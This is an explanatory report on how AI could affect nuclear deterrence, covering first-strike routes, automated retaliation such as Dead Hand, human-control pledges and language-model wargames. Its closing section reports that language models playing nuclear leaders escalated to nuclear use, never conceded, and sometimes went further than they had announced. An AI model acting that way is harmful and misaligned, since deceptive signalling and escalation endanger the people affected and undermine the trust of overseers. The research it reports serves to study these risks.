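In reality the results would not be independent. Suppose the attack still has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each submarine, but success depends entirely on one new sensor. If the sensor works, the attacker destroys all ten submarines, and if it fails, all ten survive. The chance of destroying all ten is now 90 per cent instead of 35. On average one submarine survives in both cases, but an attacker that could not tolerate a single survivor would much prefer to depend on the one sensor.

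Failures can also be linked in a way that hurts the attacker. Suppose the attacker has only enough ships to hunt nine of the ten submarines, chosen at random, and always destroys the ones it hunts. Each submarine still has a 10 per cent chance of surviving, but the chance of destroying all ten is zero. These links matter much less when the attack is very reliable. If the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each submarine, its chance of destroying all ten is between 90 and 99 per cent, however the failures are linked.

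The attacker would have more reason to worry about an unknown failure that affected every attack at once. Suppose its exercises suggest a 99 per cent chance of destroying each submarine, but there is a one in five chance that the enemy has a secret countermeasure that cuts this to 50 per cent for every submarine. The chance of destroying all ten then drops from 90 per cent to about 72 per cent. Better sensors that raised the success rate in exercises to 99.9 per cent would only increase the chance of destroying all ten to 79 per cent. The attacker could not test the system on the real submarines without risking war.

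### Tracking mobile missile launchers

Russia and China carry some of their nuclear missiles on large trucks, which hide in tunnels or under bridges and move at night or under cloud. AI is better suited to this search than to the search at sea. Winter-Levy says the United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. Engineers could use photographs of parades in Beijing to train software to recognise Chinese launchers. Radar satellites can image the ground through cloud and at night, so a large constellation of them would leave the trucks fewer chances to move unseen.

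An attacker does not need to know exactly where a mobile launcher is, because a nuclear warhead destroys vehicles over a wide area. But a land-based missile takes half an hour to arrive, and in that time a launcher driving at 60 kilometres an hour can travel 30 kilometres. On open ground, it could be anywhere in an area of about 2,800 square kilometres. If a nearby submarine fired a missile that arrived in ten minutes, the area would be about 310 square kilometres. Doubling the launcher's speed would make either area four times as large.

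The defender has cheap ways to protect its launchers, and most don't require advanced AI. It can hang nets over roads and order its launchers to send fewer radio signals. It can also build dummy launchers, so the attacker would never know how many of the launchers it had confidently detected were fake. In a crisis, the defender could shoot down satellites, though this might look like the start of a war. Winter-Levy and Lalwani add that a country with its own AI could feed false information into the channels that enemy intelligence agencies monitor.

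In June 2025, Ukraine used smuggled drones to destroy strategic bombers at Russian airfields, which were part of Russia's nuclear forces. It did so even though Russia had long said that a conventional attack on such forces could bring a nuclear response, as Foreign Affairs' *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* notes. The attack is weak evidence about finding hidden weapons, because the bombers were in the open at known bases. It also did not hit Russia's missiles or submarines.

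Missiles in fixed silos are hard to destroy without a nearly direct hit, and their owner can launch them before an attack lands, so they do not rely on hiding. Better accuracy could make them more vulnerable. Pimpale, citing work by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, suggests that very accurate missiles could destroy silos with small nuclear warheads and little fallout. He thinks a disarming strike might then kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which would weaken the moral objections that have helped restrain leaders. That estimate holds only if the enemy does not retaliate.

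### Disabling nuclear command and control

An attacker might not have to destroy the weapons if it could stop anyone from ordering their use. The American system for detecting attacks and sending such orders has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars, bunkers and aircraft. AI could help an attacker track mobile command posts, aim at satellites or, most plausibly, break into computer networks. A successful cyberattack might blind the early-warning system or delay the order to retaliate while the attacker's missiles were in flight.

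China, Russia and the United States each have command bunkers at least 700 metres underground, where they might survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon even if the attacker knew their location. To guard against hackers, the defender can keep its most important computers physically disconnected from outside networks ("air-gapped"). It can also send orders by several separate routes and check them against printed tables of random codes. Fearon points out that most damage to communications would be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the defender made repairs.

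An attacker would also struggle to prepare a cyberattack. It would need access to the enemy's networks for a long time, and if the enemy discovered the intrusion, it might think a nuclear attack was coming. The attacker could practise only on a copy of the enemy's system built from incomplete intelligence. Even a perfect cyberattack might not prevent retaliation. British submarines, for example, carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed. Russia's Dead Hand system is also meant to allow retaliation after the country has been destroyed.

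Cyberattack is the route where AI has made the most visible progress. Pimpale cites Anthropic's Mythos model as evidence that AI can find flaws in software. He thinks it unlikely that anyone could hack a launch-on-warning system outright, but he expects AI to help attackers confuse it, delay it or reduce its owner's confidence in it. Defenders can use the same tools to find and repair flaws in their own systems. Governments keep the details of these systems secret, so outsiders can't reliably tell whether attackers or defenders are ahead.

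### Near-perfect missile defence

A state with good missile defences could attack even if its first strike would leave the enemy with some nuclear missiles. Its defences would have to detect those missiles after launch, predict their paths and hit them while they travelled at about 20 times the speed of sound. AI could help distinguish warheads from decoys and speed up decisions. It might also help engineers design lighter and cheaper interceptors.

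The defences would have to be extremely reliable. Suppose one submarine survives and fires 80 warheads, and the defender has a 90 per cent chance of stopping each one. On average, eight warheads would get through, and the chance of stopping all 80 would be about one in 4,600. To have a 90 per cent chance of stopping them all, the defender would need about a 99.87 per cent chance of stopping each one.

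Missiles have usually cost less than the interceptors needed to stop them. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000, the enemy could no longer save its deterrent by building more missiles. Pimpale imagines tens of thousands of these cheaper interceptors waiting in orbit. But interceptors in low orbit circle the Earth, so only a small share would be near the launch sites at any moment. If that share were one in a hundred, the defender would need 100 interceptors, costing $10 million in total, to keep one in range.

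The accounts of two space companies that Pimpale examines also raise doubts about his tenfold saving. Research and development made up 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and administration and sales another 21 to 22 per cent. If AI did all this work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold saving, AI would also have to remove at least two thirds of production costs. Pimpale expects AI to remove some of them, because many expensive parts are made of cheap materials. For example, a device that measures which way a satellite is pointing can cost over $100,000, although its components may cost only a few thousand. But the two firms' accounts are only a rough guide to what a military programme would cost.

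An enemy would also look for other ways to deliver its weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* says that the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences by treaty in 1972 so that each would remain vulnerable to the other. The United States later left the treaty. Fearon thinks that this, and Russian fear of American defences, contributed to Russia's development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel very long distances. A state could also smuggle small nuclear bombs into enemy cities, perhaps hidden in shipments of drugs. Fearon seems to doubt that AI could detect all such smuggling.

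In 2026 no country has anything close to such a defence. The United States is pursuing a large system called Golden Dome. Winter-Levy says the United States might spend about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on defences that could perhaps stop North Korea's long-range missiles, but not Russia's.

### Why the sceptics expect deterrence to last

A disarming strike would have to succeed by several of these routes at once. It might involve thousands of steps, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation against the real enemy. If 1,000 steps all had to work and each had a 99.9 per cent chance of working, the plan would have about a 37 per cent chance of success. Backup systems would improve the odds, but they would also add hardware and software that could fail. Fearon doubts that even a very capable AI could estimate the chance of success reliably, because it would have no data from similar attacks.

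He also argues that no intelligence could predict some things. If a general secretly tosses a coin to decide where to send a missile truck, a foreign AI can't know the result before the general gives the order. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher whom Fearon cites, thinks that combining sensor data well enough for a splendid first strike may be too complex a problem for any possible computer. Winter-Levy is not sure this is true but agrees that the problems are very hard.

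The attacker's leaders would then have to trust their AI with the lives of their own people. Lalwani imagines someone telling the president that an AI knows where all of China's nuclear weapons are. The president might not believe it, and even if he did, he might be unwilling to launch hundreds of warheads. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not use them against the Soviet Union. This is only modest evidence of restraint, because it had few bombs at the time and could not have been sure of a quick victory.

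Economic power also would not make up for a failure to disarm the enemy. The United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic output, but they have not been able to make it give up its nuclear weapons. Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in risk, which the poorer side can win if it cares more about the outcome.

Some strategists think a first strike need not be perfect to be worthwhile. Supporters of "damage limitation", an idea that has long influenced American policy, see a great difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. Most academic specialists reply that no leader would choose to lose even two. Both may be right, depending on what the leader expects to happen without a first strike. Suppose 300 warheads will hit a country if the enemy attacks first, but only 5 if the country does. If its leader thinks being hit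 by 5 warheads would be a third as bad as being hit by 300, striking first looks better once the chance of an enemy attack is above one in three. If the leader considers each warhead equally bad, the threshold is below 2 per cent. AI that could destroy most of an enemy's weapons might therefore give a leader little reason to strike first in peacetime, but a strong reason in a crisis, when an enemy attack seems more likely.

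### Could superintelligence defeat the countermeasures?

Humans can foresee all these countermeasures, but a superintelligence might find methods that nobody has thought of. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* suggests that a government with automated military research could move years, decades or even centuries ahead of its rivals. Rendall and colleagues say that humans speculating about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. They also criticise Fearon for discounting superintelligence on the grounds that nobody can define what it could do.

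Fearon's reason is practical. If people can give AI any power they like, he says, every defence fails by assumption, and the discussion turns into Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. He admits he has no answer to an AI that could control the minds of a country's leaders, but says that in that case nuclear weapons might not be among the five biggest problems.

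The comparison with gorillas is a good reason to be less confident that deterrence will last, but we can't use it to estimate how likely deterrence is to fail, or when. Gorillas also never had a weapon that could destroy human cities half an hour after an attack. A superintelligence would face an enemy that was already armed, and it would have to find a method that worked against every weapon the first time. Even if it found one, its owners would have to believe an explanation of why it would work that they might not understand.

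Speed is a stronger reason to doubt the sceptics. A defender can build decoys or add submarines only if it notices the danger and has time to respond. Winter-Levy says the risk depends on whether AI gives the attacker an advantage faster than the defender can adapt. If AI progress were very rapid, or the defender's bureaucracy very slow, a first strike could for a time be much more likely to work. He and Lalwani think governments should take this possibility seriously even if it is improbable.

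The defender would almost certainly notice a rival launching thousands of interceptors or filling the ocean with sensors. But it would see no change if the rival used better software to analyse data it already collected. The rival would struggle to use this secret method for blackmail, because a threat would prompt the defender to change its procedures. The method would be most valuable in a surprise attack. The sceptics' case is therefore strong if progress is gradual, but much weaker if a rival suddenly and secretly gets better at finding weapons, especially against a small arsenal.

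### The danger of a doubted deterrent

A country can start to doubt its deterrent even if its weapons are safe from attack. Lt. Gen. John Shanahan, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, warns that an enemy's use of AI to locate submarines could erode a country's confidence that it could retaliate. Because the enemy's AI capabilities are hard to measure from abroad, the threatened government may assume that its submarines can be found.

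Winter-Levy and Lalwani write that such a government could build more warheads, spread its weapons over more mobile launchers and order the launchers to drive faster. If it feared that the enemy could intercept its messages or cut its communications, it could let junior officers decide when to fire, or remove some of the steps needed to order a launch. In the 1950s President Eisenhower reportedly gave some regional commanders authority to use nuclear weapons because communications were poor. Some governments might even consider automating retaliation.

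Each of these steps would make the weapons harder to destroy but easier to use by mistake. A launcher driving fast at night is more likely to crash. An officer who has lost contact with the capital might mistake a power cut for an attack. Winter-Levy and Lalwani are especially worried about countries with less money and less experience managing nuclear weapons, such as India and Pakistan. Rivals might also see dispersed launchers as preparation for war and respond in the same way.

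A frightened government may also rely more on launching on warning. Pimpale expects this pressure to begin before anyone has built the systems he describes, because governments will react to what they think their rivals will soon be able to do. Fear would also make leaders more likely to believe an alarm. Suppose that during a crisis the early-warning system has one chance in 1,000 of giving a false alarm, and would certainly detect a real attack. If leaders think the chance of an attack is one in 10,000, they should conclude that an alarm has only about a 9 per cent chance of being real. If they come to believe that the enemy can disarm them, they might put the chance of an attack at one in 100, and the same alarm would then seem about 91 per cent likely to be real.

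The fear can also be mutual. The stronger country may not want to attack, but it will know that its rival is afraid and might fire early, which puts both in the position of Fearon's gunslingers. Fearon thinks a first strike planned in peacetime is unlikely, and he worries more about this mutual fear in a severe crisis or at the start of a war. The best remedy he sees is for countries to make their forces more likely to survive an attack. Submarines and deep bunkers do this without shortening the time for decisions, unlike delegated authority and launch on warning.

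An older estimate put a number on some of these dangers. In *Examining pathways through which narrow AI systems might increase the likelihood of nuclear war* (2023), a blog post for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Oliver Guest considered narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks. He thought it made nuclear war about 30 per cent more likely over the next 30 years than it would otherwise be. This is a relative increase. If the risk without these effects were 10 per cent, for example, it would rise to 13 per cent, and his four pathways would contribute as follows:

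| Pathway | Share of the added risk | Added risk if the starting risk is 10 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker second-strike capability, real or perceived | 45 per cent | 1.35 percentage points |
| AI with some authority to launch nuclear weapons | 30 per cent | 0.9 points |
| Worse information for leaders | 20 per cent | 0.6 points |
| Incidents with autonomous conventional weapons, or shifts in military power that they cause | 5 per cent | 0.15 points |

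Guest based these figures on his own judgement, informed mostly by reading he did in early 2022, rather than on a formal model. He assumed that nobody would build transformative AI in that period, so the estimate excludes the danger that a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power. He gave the largest share to weaker second-strike capability, even though he tentatively thought that narrow AI would not really undermine deterrence. He thought leaders who wrongly believed that their own or their enemy's weapons had become vulnerable would still be more likely to strike first.

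## Automatic nuclear retaliation, from the Soviet Dead Hand to AI

A government that doubts its nuclear deterrent might automate part of its retaliation, so that killing its leaders would not prevent a response. Even without goals of its own, such a machine could start a nuclear war while doing exactly what its owners built it to do, because its sensors were wrong or something happened that nobody had planned for.

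### How Dead Hand worked

In the early 1980s Soviet leaders feared that an American attack on Moscow could kill everyone with the authority to order retaliation. Their answer was Perimeter, nicknamed Dead Hand, which entered service in 1985. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, describe its main steps:

1. Someone turns the system on.
2. Sensors that measure radiation, ground tremors and air pressure look for signs that a nuclear weapon has exploded on Soviet territory.
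3. If they find any, the system checks whether it still has a communications link to the leadership.
4. If the link is dead, the system assumes that the leaders are too, and transfers launch authority to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker.

The officer could then launch special rockets, which would fly across the country and radio any surviving missiles the order to fire.

Humans therefore still had to turn the system on and give the final order. The final order was a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because the officer giving it would be cut off from Moscow and would have little information except what came from the system. In *The Dead Hand* (2009), the journalist David Hoffman reports that Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version and rejected it. Former Soviet officials have disagreed about whether the system could also fire with nobody in the bunker.

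Perimeter's present state is also unclear. The commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakaev, said in 2011 that the system still existed and was on duty. In 2025 the former president Dmitry Medvedev brought up Dead Hand in an online quarrel with Donald Trump, who responded by announcing that he had moved two nuclear submarines. Russia has not said whether the system is always on, whether an officer still makes the final decision or whether any part of it uses AI. Russia also benefits if its enemies believe the system works, so official statements are weak evidence that it does.

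### What Petrov did

On 26 September 1983 Soviet satellites indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had a few minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He thought a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles, he did not trust the new satellite system, and ground radars had not detected anything. He reported a malfunction. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had probably caused the false alarm.

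Schwartz and Horowitz say that if Petrov had reported an attack, Soviet leaders might have retaliated immediately. They might instead have waited for the radars, which would have shown nothing, so we can't be sure he prevented a war. But he asked whether an attack made sense, which the computer could not have done unless someone had programmed it to.

A programmer could have added a rule afterwards to ignore attacks by fewer than ten missiles. That rule would not have filtered out the false alarm of November 1979, when a training exercise loaded into American warning computers looked like a massive Soviet attack. American officers checked their other sensors and found no missiles.

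As an invented example, suppose a warning system gives one false alarm every ten years. A machine that retaliates after every alarm would start a war within about a decade. If an officer decides instead, and believes only one false alarm in 20, the average wait rises to 200 years. But the officer might also refuse to fire after a real attack, which is why some strategists want to remove him. He may also be less sceptical than Petrov was, and Schwartz and Horowitz worry that automation bias could lead the next officer to trust the warning system.

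Perimeter would not have reacted to Petrov's false alarm even if it had been on, because its sensors detected explosions rather than missiles in flight. A system that waits for explosions should make far fewer mistakes than one that launches on warning. It could still launch by mistake if, for example, a terrorist bomb or an accident with one of the country's own warheads coincided with a communications failure.

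### Two reasons to automate

The Soviet Union built Dead Hand to guarantee retaliation. In 2019, two American writers, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, suggested for a similar reason that the United States might need an automated response based on AI. They argued that hypersonic missiles, stealthy cruise missiles and underwater nuclear drones leave so little time to respond that an enemy might destroy the American command system before anyone could give an order.

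Such a guarantee could also make leaders more patient. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on Perimeter, told the journalist Nicholas Thompson in 2009 that it was supposed to restrain hotheads. A leader who received a doubtful warning could turn the system on and wait, knowing that the country would still retaliate if the attack was real and killed him. This is a serious argument because the alternative, launching on warning, may be more dangerous.

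But a strong nuclear power can deter an attack without guaranteeing retaliation. Suppose an enemy would gain 1 by attacking and lose 100 if the victim retaliated. The enemy should hold back if the chance of retaliation is more than about 1 per cent. If the officer in the bunker would refuse to fire one time in five, the chance of retaliation would still be 80 per cent, which is far more than enough.

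The other reason to automate is to make a threat credible. A nuclear-armed opponent may not believe a leader's threat, since carrying it out could be suicidal. The economist Thomas Schelling compared such contests to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. One way to win is to throw your steering wheel out of the window where the other driver can see it. Leaders can similarly commit themselves by staking their reputations, raising the alert level of their forces or letting junior officers decide when to fire, but a person still has to choose to launch, and an automated system would remove more of that choice.

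A secret system can reassure its owners, as Perimeter did, but cannot deter an enemy that does not know about it. To back up a threat, a government has to publicise the system and prove that it is on and that nobody will turn it off. This would be difficult to prove, because a leader with a hidden off switch would make the same announcement. A state could also use an automated threat for aggression, by seizing a neighbour's territory and then announcing that any attempt to take it back would trigger a nuclear launch.

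### An experiment on British MPs and the public

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether people find an automated threat more convincing. They ran three survey experiments in Britain and registered their predictions in advance. The first surveyed 800 members of the public in September 2023, the second about 1,060 in February 2024, and the third 117 members of Parliament (MPs) in October 2024. The mix of parties among the MPs was close to that of the House of Commons.

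The participants read about a crisis in 2030 in which Russia, still under Vladimir Putin, has invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain is obliged to help defend. Putin's threat came in three versions:

- **Ambiguous.** He warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia, without mentioning nuclear weapons.
- **Explicit, under human control.** Russia will immediately fire at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO does this.
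- **Explicit, automated.** The threat is the same, but Russian AI will launch the weapon automatically if early-warning systems detect NATO missiles or aircraft.

In both explicit versions, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that Putin has given the order. In the automated version, they also confirm that the system is on. Members of the public read the ambiguous version and then one of the explicit ones, while the MPs read all three. Both groups then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, and said whether they would support crossing it.

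In the first experiment, people who read the automated version put the chance of nuclear use about 12.3 percentage points higher, and the chance of a mistaken launch over 13 points higher, than people who read the version with human control. Of those who read the automated version, 20 per cent strongly opposed defying Putin, compared with 10.9 per cent of the other group.

The first experiment told people outright that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. The second left that statement out to make the test harder. People still found the automated threat more credible, but the difference in their willingness to defy it was no longer statistically significant.

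The MPs read the same wording as the second group, and automation affected them less:

| MPs' average answer | Ambiguous | Explicit, human | Explicit, automated | Effect of automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% | 0.56 points, not significant |
| Opposition to crossing it, on a seven-point scale | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 0.18 points, p ≈ 0.04 |
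| Chance of a mistaken launch | not reported | 26.3% | 28.2% | 1.61 points, not significant |

(The effects differ slightly from what you get by subtracting the averages, perhaps because some MPs skipped questions.)

The share of MPs who would support crossing the line was about 9 percentage points lower when the threat was automated than when Putin kept control. If automation had no real effect, the chance of seeing a difference at least this large would be about 1 per cent (a p-value of 0.01). The paper's p-values appear to test for an effect in one direction only. If so, the 95 per cent confidence interval is roughly 1 to 17 points for the 9-point difference, and from just below zero to about 0.4 for the 0.18-point effect. Automation probably made the MPs somewhat more cautious, but the effect could be tiny.

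The MPs were less willing to defy the automated threat even though they did not think it more likely to end in nuclear war. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, since nobody can bargain with a computer, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters. Schwartz and Horowitz infer that governments may have some incentive to automate nuclear threats, though the result on credibility suggests that the incentive is "somewhat limited". They do not recommend automating nuclear threats, and they propose international agreements to limit automation.

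Making the threat explicit raised MPs' opposition to crossing the line by 0.39 points even with Putin in control, and automation added only 0.18. A leader could therefore get about two thirds of the benefit from an explicit threat, without automating retaliation. But explicit threats also made the public more willing to raise defence spending and less willing to give up Britain's nuclear weapons.

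The experiment probably overstates how well an automated threat would work in practice, because participants were told that the system was on, which would be one of the main things in doubt in a real crisis. But it could also understate the effect, because MPs answering a survey were not risking anyone's life, and a prime minister facing a real threat might be much more frightened.

### Would any government do it?

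AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that no government is likely to let a machine decide on a launch, for four main reasons:

- **Technology.** There are no data from real nuclear wars to train an AI on, and enemies could feed it false information.
- **Law.** The US Congress and an agreement between the American and Chinese presidents both support human control.
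- **Politics.** Leaders would not give up the most important decision of their lives. Voters would punish an elected leader who proposed it, and dictators are even less inclined to share power.
- **Military need.** Armed forces want AI to find and hit moving targets quickly, whereas most nuclear targets are large and chosen in advance. In a study of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI projects, none concerned nuclear decisions.

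The political argument is convincing as long as the leader expects to be alive. But a system like Perimeter operates after the leader has died, so he gives up nothing by building it. It lets him take revenge even after he is dead, which may especially appeal to a dictator.

The technical argument is weaker against simple systems. Soviet engineers were able to build Perimeter without modern AI or data from a nuclear war because it followed a short list of rules instead of judging a complicated situation. A government that wanted only to guarantee retaliation could build a similar system today.

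Weaker states also have more to gain from automating retaliation. North Korea could do less damage than Russia, so it needs a higher chance of retaliating to deter an attack. If its enemy would gain 1 by attacking and lose 10 if North Korea retaliated, that chance would have to be more than 10 per cent. If killing Kim Jong Un and cutting his communications would reduce it to 5 per cent, an automated system could raise it enough to deter the attack.

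Kim has had reasons to worry about being captured or killed. In January 2026 American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and in February Israel, with American support, killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. North Korea revised its constitution in March. Bulin's *North Koreaʼs constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike* says that Article 89 now lets Kim delegate the use of nuclear weapons to a command whose members he appoints. A separate North Korean law on nuclear policy requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an enemy attack endangers the command system.

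The constitution suggests that officers would fire on orders Kim had given them in advance, although some news reports took the policy to mean a machine like Dead Hand. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : comment l'assassinat de Khamenei a poussé Kim Jong-un dans ses retranchements* (2026) notes that South Korean intelligence did not say whether North Korea has any technical means of launching automatically. It also quotes Andrei Lankov, a historian of North Korea, who thinks such an arrangement probably already existed informally, but that officers would now feel legally bound to fire.

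So the best current test supports AI Frontiers, but only narrowly. Kim seems to have delegated the decision to people, but he has told them to act much as a machine would. An officer who followed these orders strictly would not ask, as Petrov did, whether the warning was real. Kim might also come to prefer a machine, because officers who can launch nuclear weapons without him could use that power in a coup.

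Automatic retaliation also faces practical obstacles. SIPRI's count lists no deployed warheads for North Korea, Pakistan or Israel. If their warheads are in storage, no machine can fire them until someone puts them on missiles, and an enemy might notice that and take it as preparation for war.

A frightened government could still decide the risk was worth taking. Suppose its leaders think there is a 2 per cent chance each year that an enemy will attack and destroy them, and that an automatic system would halve that chance. If they consider a mistaken launch equally disastrous, they should accept up to a 1 per cent chance of one each year. Over 30 years, that adds up to about a 26 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war by mistake. People in other countries would bear much of that risk without having agreed to it.

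The United States and China have little reason to take that risk while they can rely on other ways of retaliating. North Korea has more reason, and other nuclear states might too if they believed a rival's AI could find and destroy their weapons.

### What the nuclear powers have promised

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made some public statement in favour of human control. The table quotes them from the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026:

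| State | Statement |
|---|---|
| United States | Will always keep "a human 'in the loop'", both in informing the president's choice to begin or end nuclear use and in carrying it out (May 2026) |
| Russia | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" (2026, unofficial translation) |
| China | Affirmed with the United States "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (November 2024) |
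| United Kingdom | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" (June 2022) |
| France | With Britain and the United States, promised "human control and involvement for all actions critical to" nuclear decisions (August 2022) |
| India | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" (February 2026) |
| Pakistan | Called meaningful human control "a principle Pakistan supports" and urged all nuclear states to endorse it |
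| Israel | None listed |
| North Korea | None listed |

Israel does not officially acknowledge having nuclear weapons, so a promise about who controls them would be awkward. North Korea's omission is more worrying because its law provides for automatic strikes.

These statements are not treaties, and they differ in what they cover. The American and French wording includes actions that inform a decision, so it could apply to an AI that only gives advice. The Chinese and Indian wording covers only the decision itself. Russia could say that Perimeter complies with the Russian statement, provided an officer in the bunker gives the final order. A government might claim that a fully automatic system was under human control because a human had turned it on. The Arms Control Association points out that the nuclear powers have not agreed on any definitions or ways to hold each other accountable. Compliance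 would also be hard to verify, because the satellites used to count missile silos cannot show what software does.

China has shown that governments can change their positions on this issue. In September 2024 it declined to sign a non-binding pledge on human control at a summit in Seoul, according to GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment* (2024). Two months later Xi Jinping affirmed the principle with President Biden.

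Progress since then has been slow. In February 2026 the United States and China stayed out of a broader pledge on military AI that Britain and France signed, as Asia Financial's *China, US Opt Out of Global Pledge on AI Use* reports. Before Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen that November, their officials discussed a joint commitment to limit AI in nuclear command systems. Russia was cautious because such limits could restrict its military freedom, according to Fakti.bg's *China, Russia and the US Discuss AI Restrictions on Nuclear Arsenals*. The three leaders' declaration of 19 November reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. Neither ECFR's *From declaration to feasibility* nor Croucher's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (2026) mentions any promise in it to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons.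 Trump did say he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

Two weeks later, at a UN conference, the 75 countries that have ratified the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on every nuclear-armed state to ensure human control of all weapons. All nine of those states boycotted the conference, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*.

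## AI advice in a crisis: simulated nuclear wars and a false intelligence report in 2026

A leader who keeps the final decision over nuclear weapons still depends on other people, and increasingly on software, for information. In *AI and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin (2025) asks what it means to keep a human "in the loop" if the president learns about a crisis only from screens driven by GPT, the family of language models behind ChatGPT. Some of the nuclear powers' promises of human control would allow this, because they cover only the decision to launch.

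Researchers have had language models play national leaders in imaginary crises to study what advice the models might give. In one reported case from 2026, officers nearly acted on a chatbot's mistake without knowing it came from a chatbot.

### Three language models in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026), of King's College London, had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear superpowers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Payne based the two countries loosely on the Cold War superpowers. One had better technology, while the other had stronger conventional forces and a leader willing to take risks.

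On each turn, a model went through three steps:

1. It wrote an assessment of the situation, its opponent and its own abilities.
2. It predicted what the opponent would do next.
3. It announced what it intended to do and then privately chose what it would actually do.

Both models moved at the same time, so neither could wait for the other's move. They chose from a ladder of 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear exchange, adapted from one by the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn. Payne scored each option from −95 to 1,000 but showed the models only a written description. Occasionally the software replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, to represent a technical failure or a disobedient officer. The opponent was shown the action but was not told it was an accident.

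The table shows the share of games in which each model reached each of four levels of the ladder. (Each model played 14 times, counting a game against itself twice.) Tactical nuclear weapons are meant for military targets on or near the battlefield, while strategic ones are aimed at the enemy's homeland.

| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signals, such as raised alerts | 100% | 100% | 93% |
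| Use of tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic nuclear strikes | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Full strategic nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Both of GPT-5.2's full-scale wars were accidents. It had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and a wider campaign of nuclear strikes in the other, and the software escalated each choice to full-scale war. Only Gemini chose full-scale war, by the fourth turn of a scenario about fear of a first strike.

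Most press coverage reduced the simulations to one number, 95 per cent. *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, by Jacobs, gives it as the share of games in which at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons. Payne gives the same number for games in which both sides made nuclear signals. Both figures may be correct, since 95 per cent is 20 games out of 21, but nuclear signalling, such as raising an alert, is far less serious than using a nuclear weapon.

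The models behaved very differently in the twelve games that had a deadline. Without one, GPT-5.2 lost to every other model it faced and used tactical nuclear weapons only 17 per cent of the time. With a deadline, it used them every time and won six of its eight games against the other models. In one of these games it acted with restraint for 18 turns, and Gemini predicted that it would stick to conventional forces. Then, with time almost up, GPT-5.2 ordered nuclear strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets in the disputed theater". This was one of the two choices that the accident rule turned into full-scale war.

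Claude was more consistently aggressive. At low stakes it did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time, which built trust. Once a crisis reached the nuclear level, it usually went further than it had said it would. In the game against a copy of itself, it wrote that it might be giving too little weight to the risks of escalation, and on the same turn it threatened strategic nuclear strikes.

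In roughly 650 choices, the models never made a concession, even when they were losing badly. Eight of the 30 options were concessions of some kind, so a player choosing at random would have picked one more than a quarter of the time. The models' mildest choice was to return to the starting position, which they did 45 times. Payne suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to give in, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. Two players that never concede would struggle to reach the kind of settlement that Fearon thinks should nearly always exist.

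Threats were not much of a deterrent in Payne's games either. The conflict escalated faster when both sides made believable threats, and when one model used tactical nuclear weapons, Jacobs reports, the other backed down only 18 per cent of the time. The British MPs in Schwartz and Horowitz's study, by contrast, became somewhat more cautious when the threat they faced was automated. James Johnson, a security researcher at the University of Aberdeen whom Jacobs quotes, thinks AI may strengthen deterrence by making threats more believable.

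### Earlier and later experiments

Rivera and colleagues saw this before Payne did, in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). They put copies of one language model in charge of eight imaginary countries for 14 turns, then repeated the simulation with four other models. All five models tended to escalate, often unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Payne thinks that earlier studies of this kind were too simple to show how players build reputations and learn from each other.

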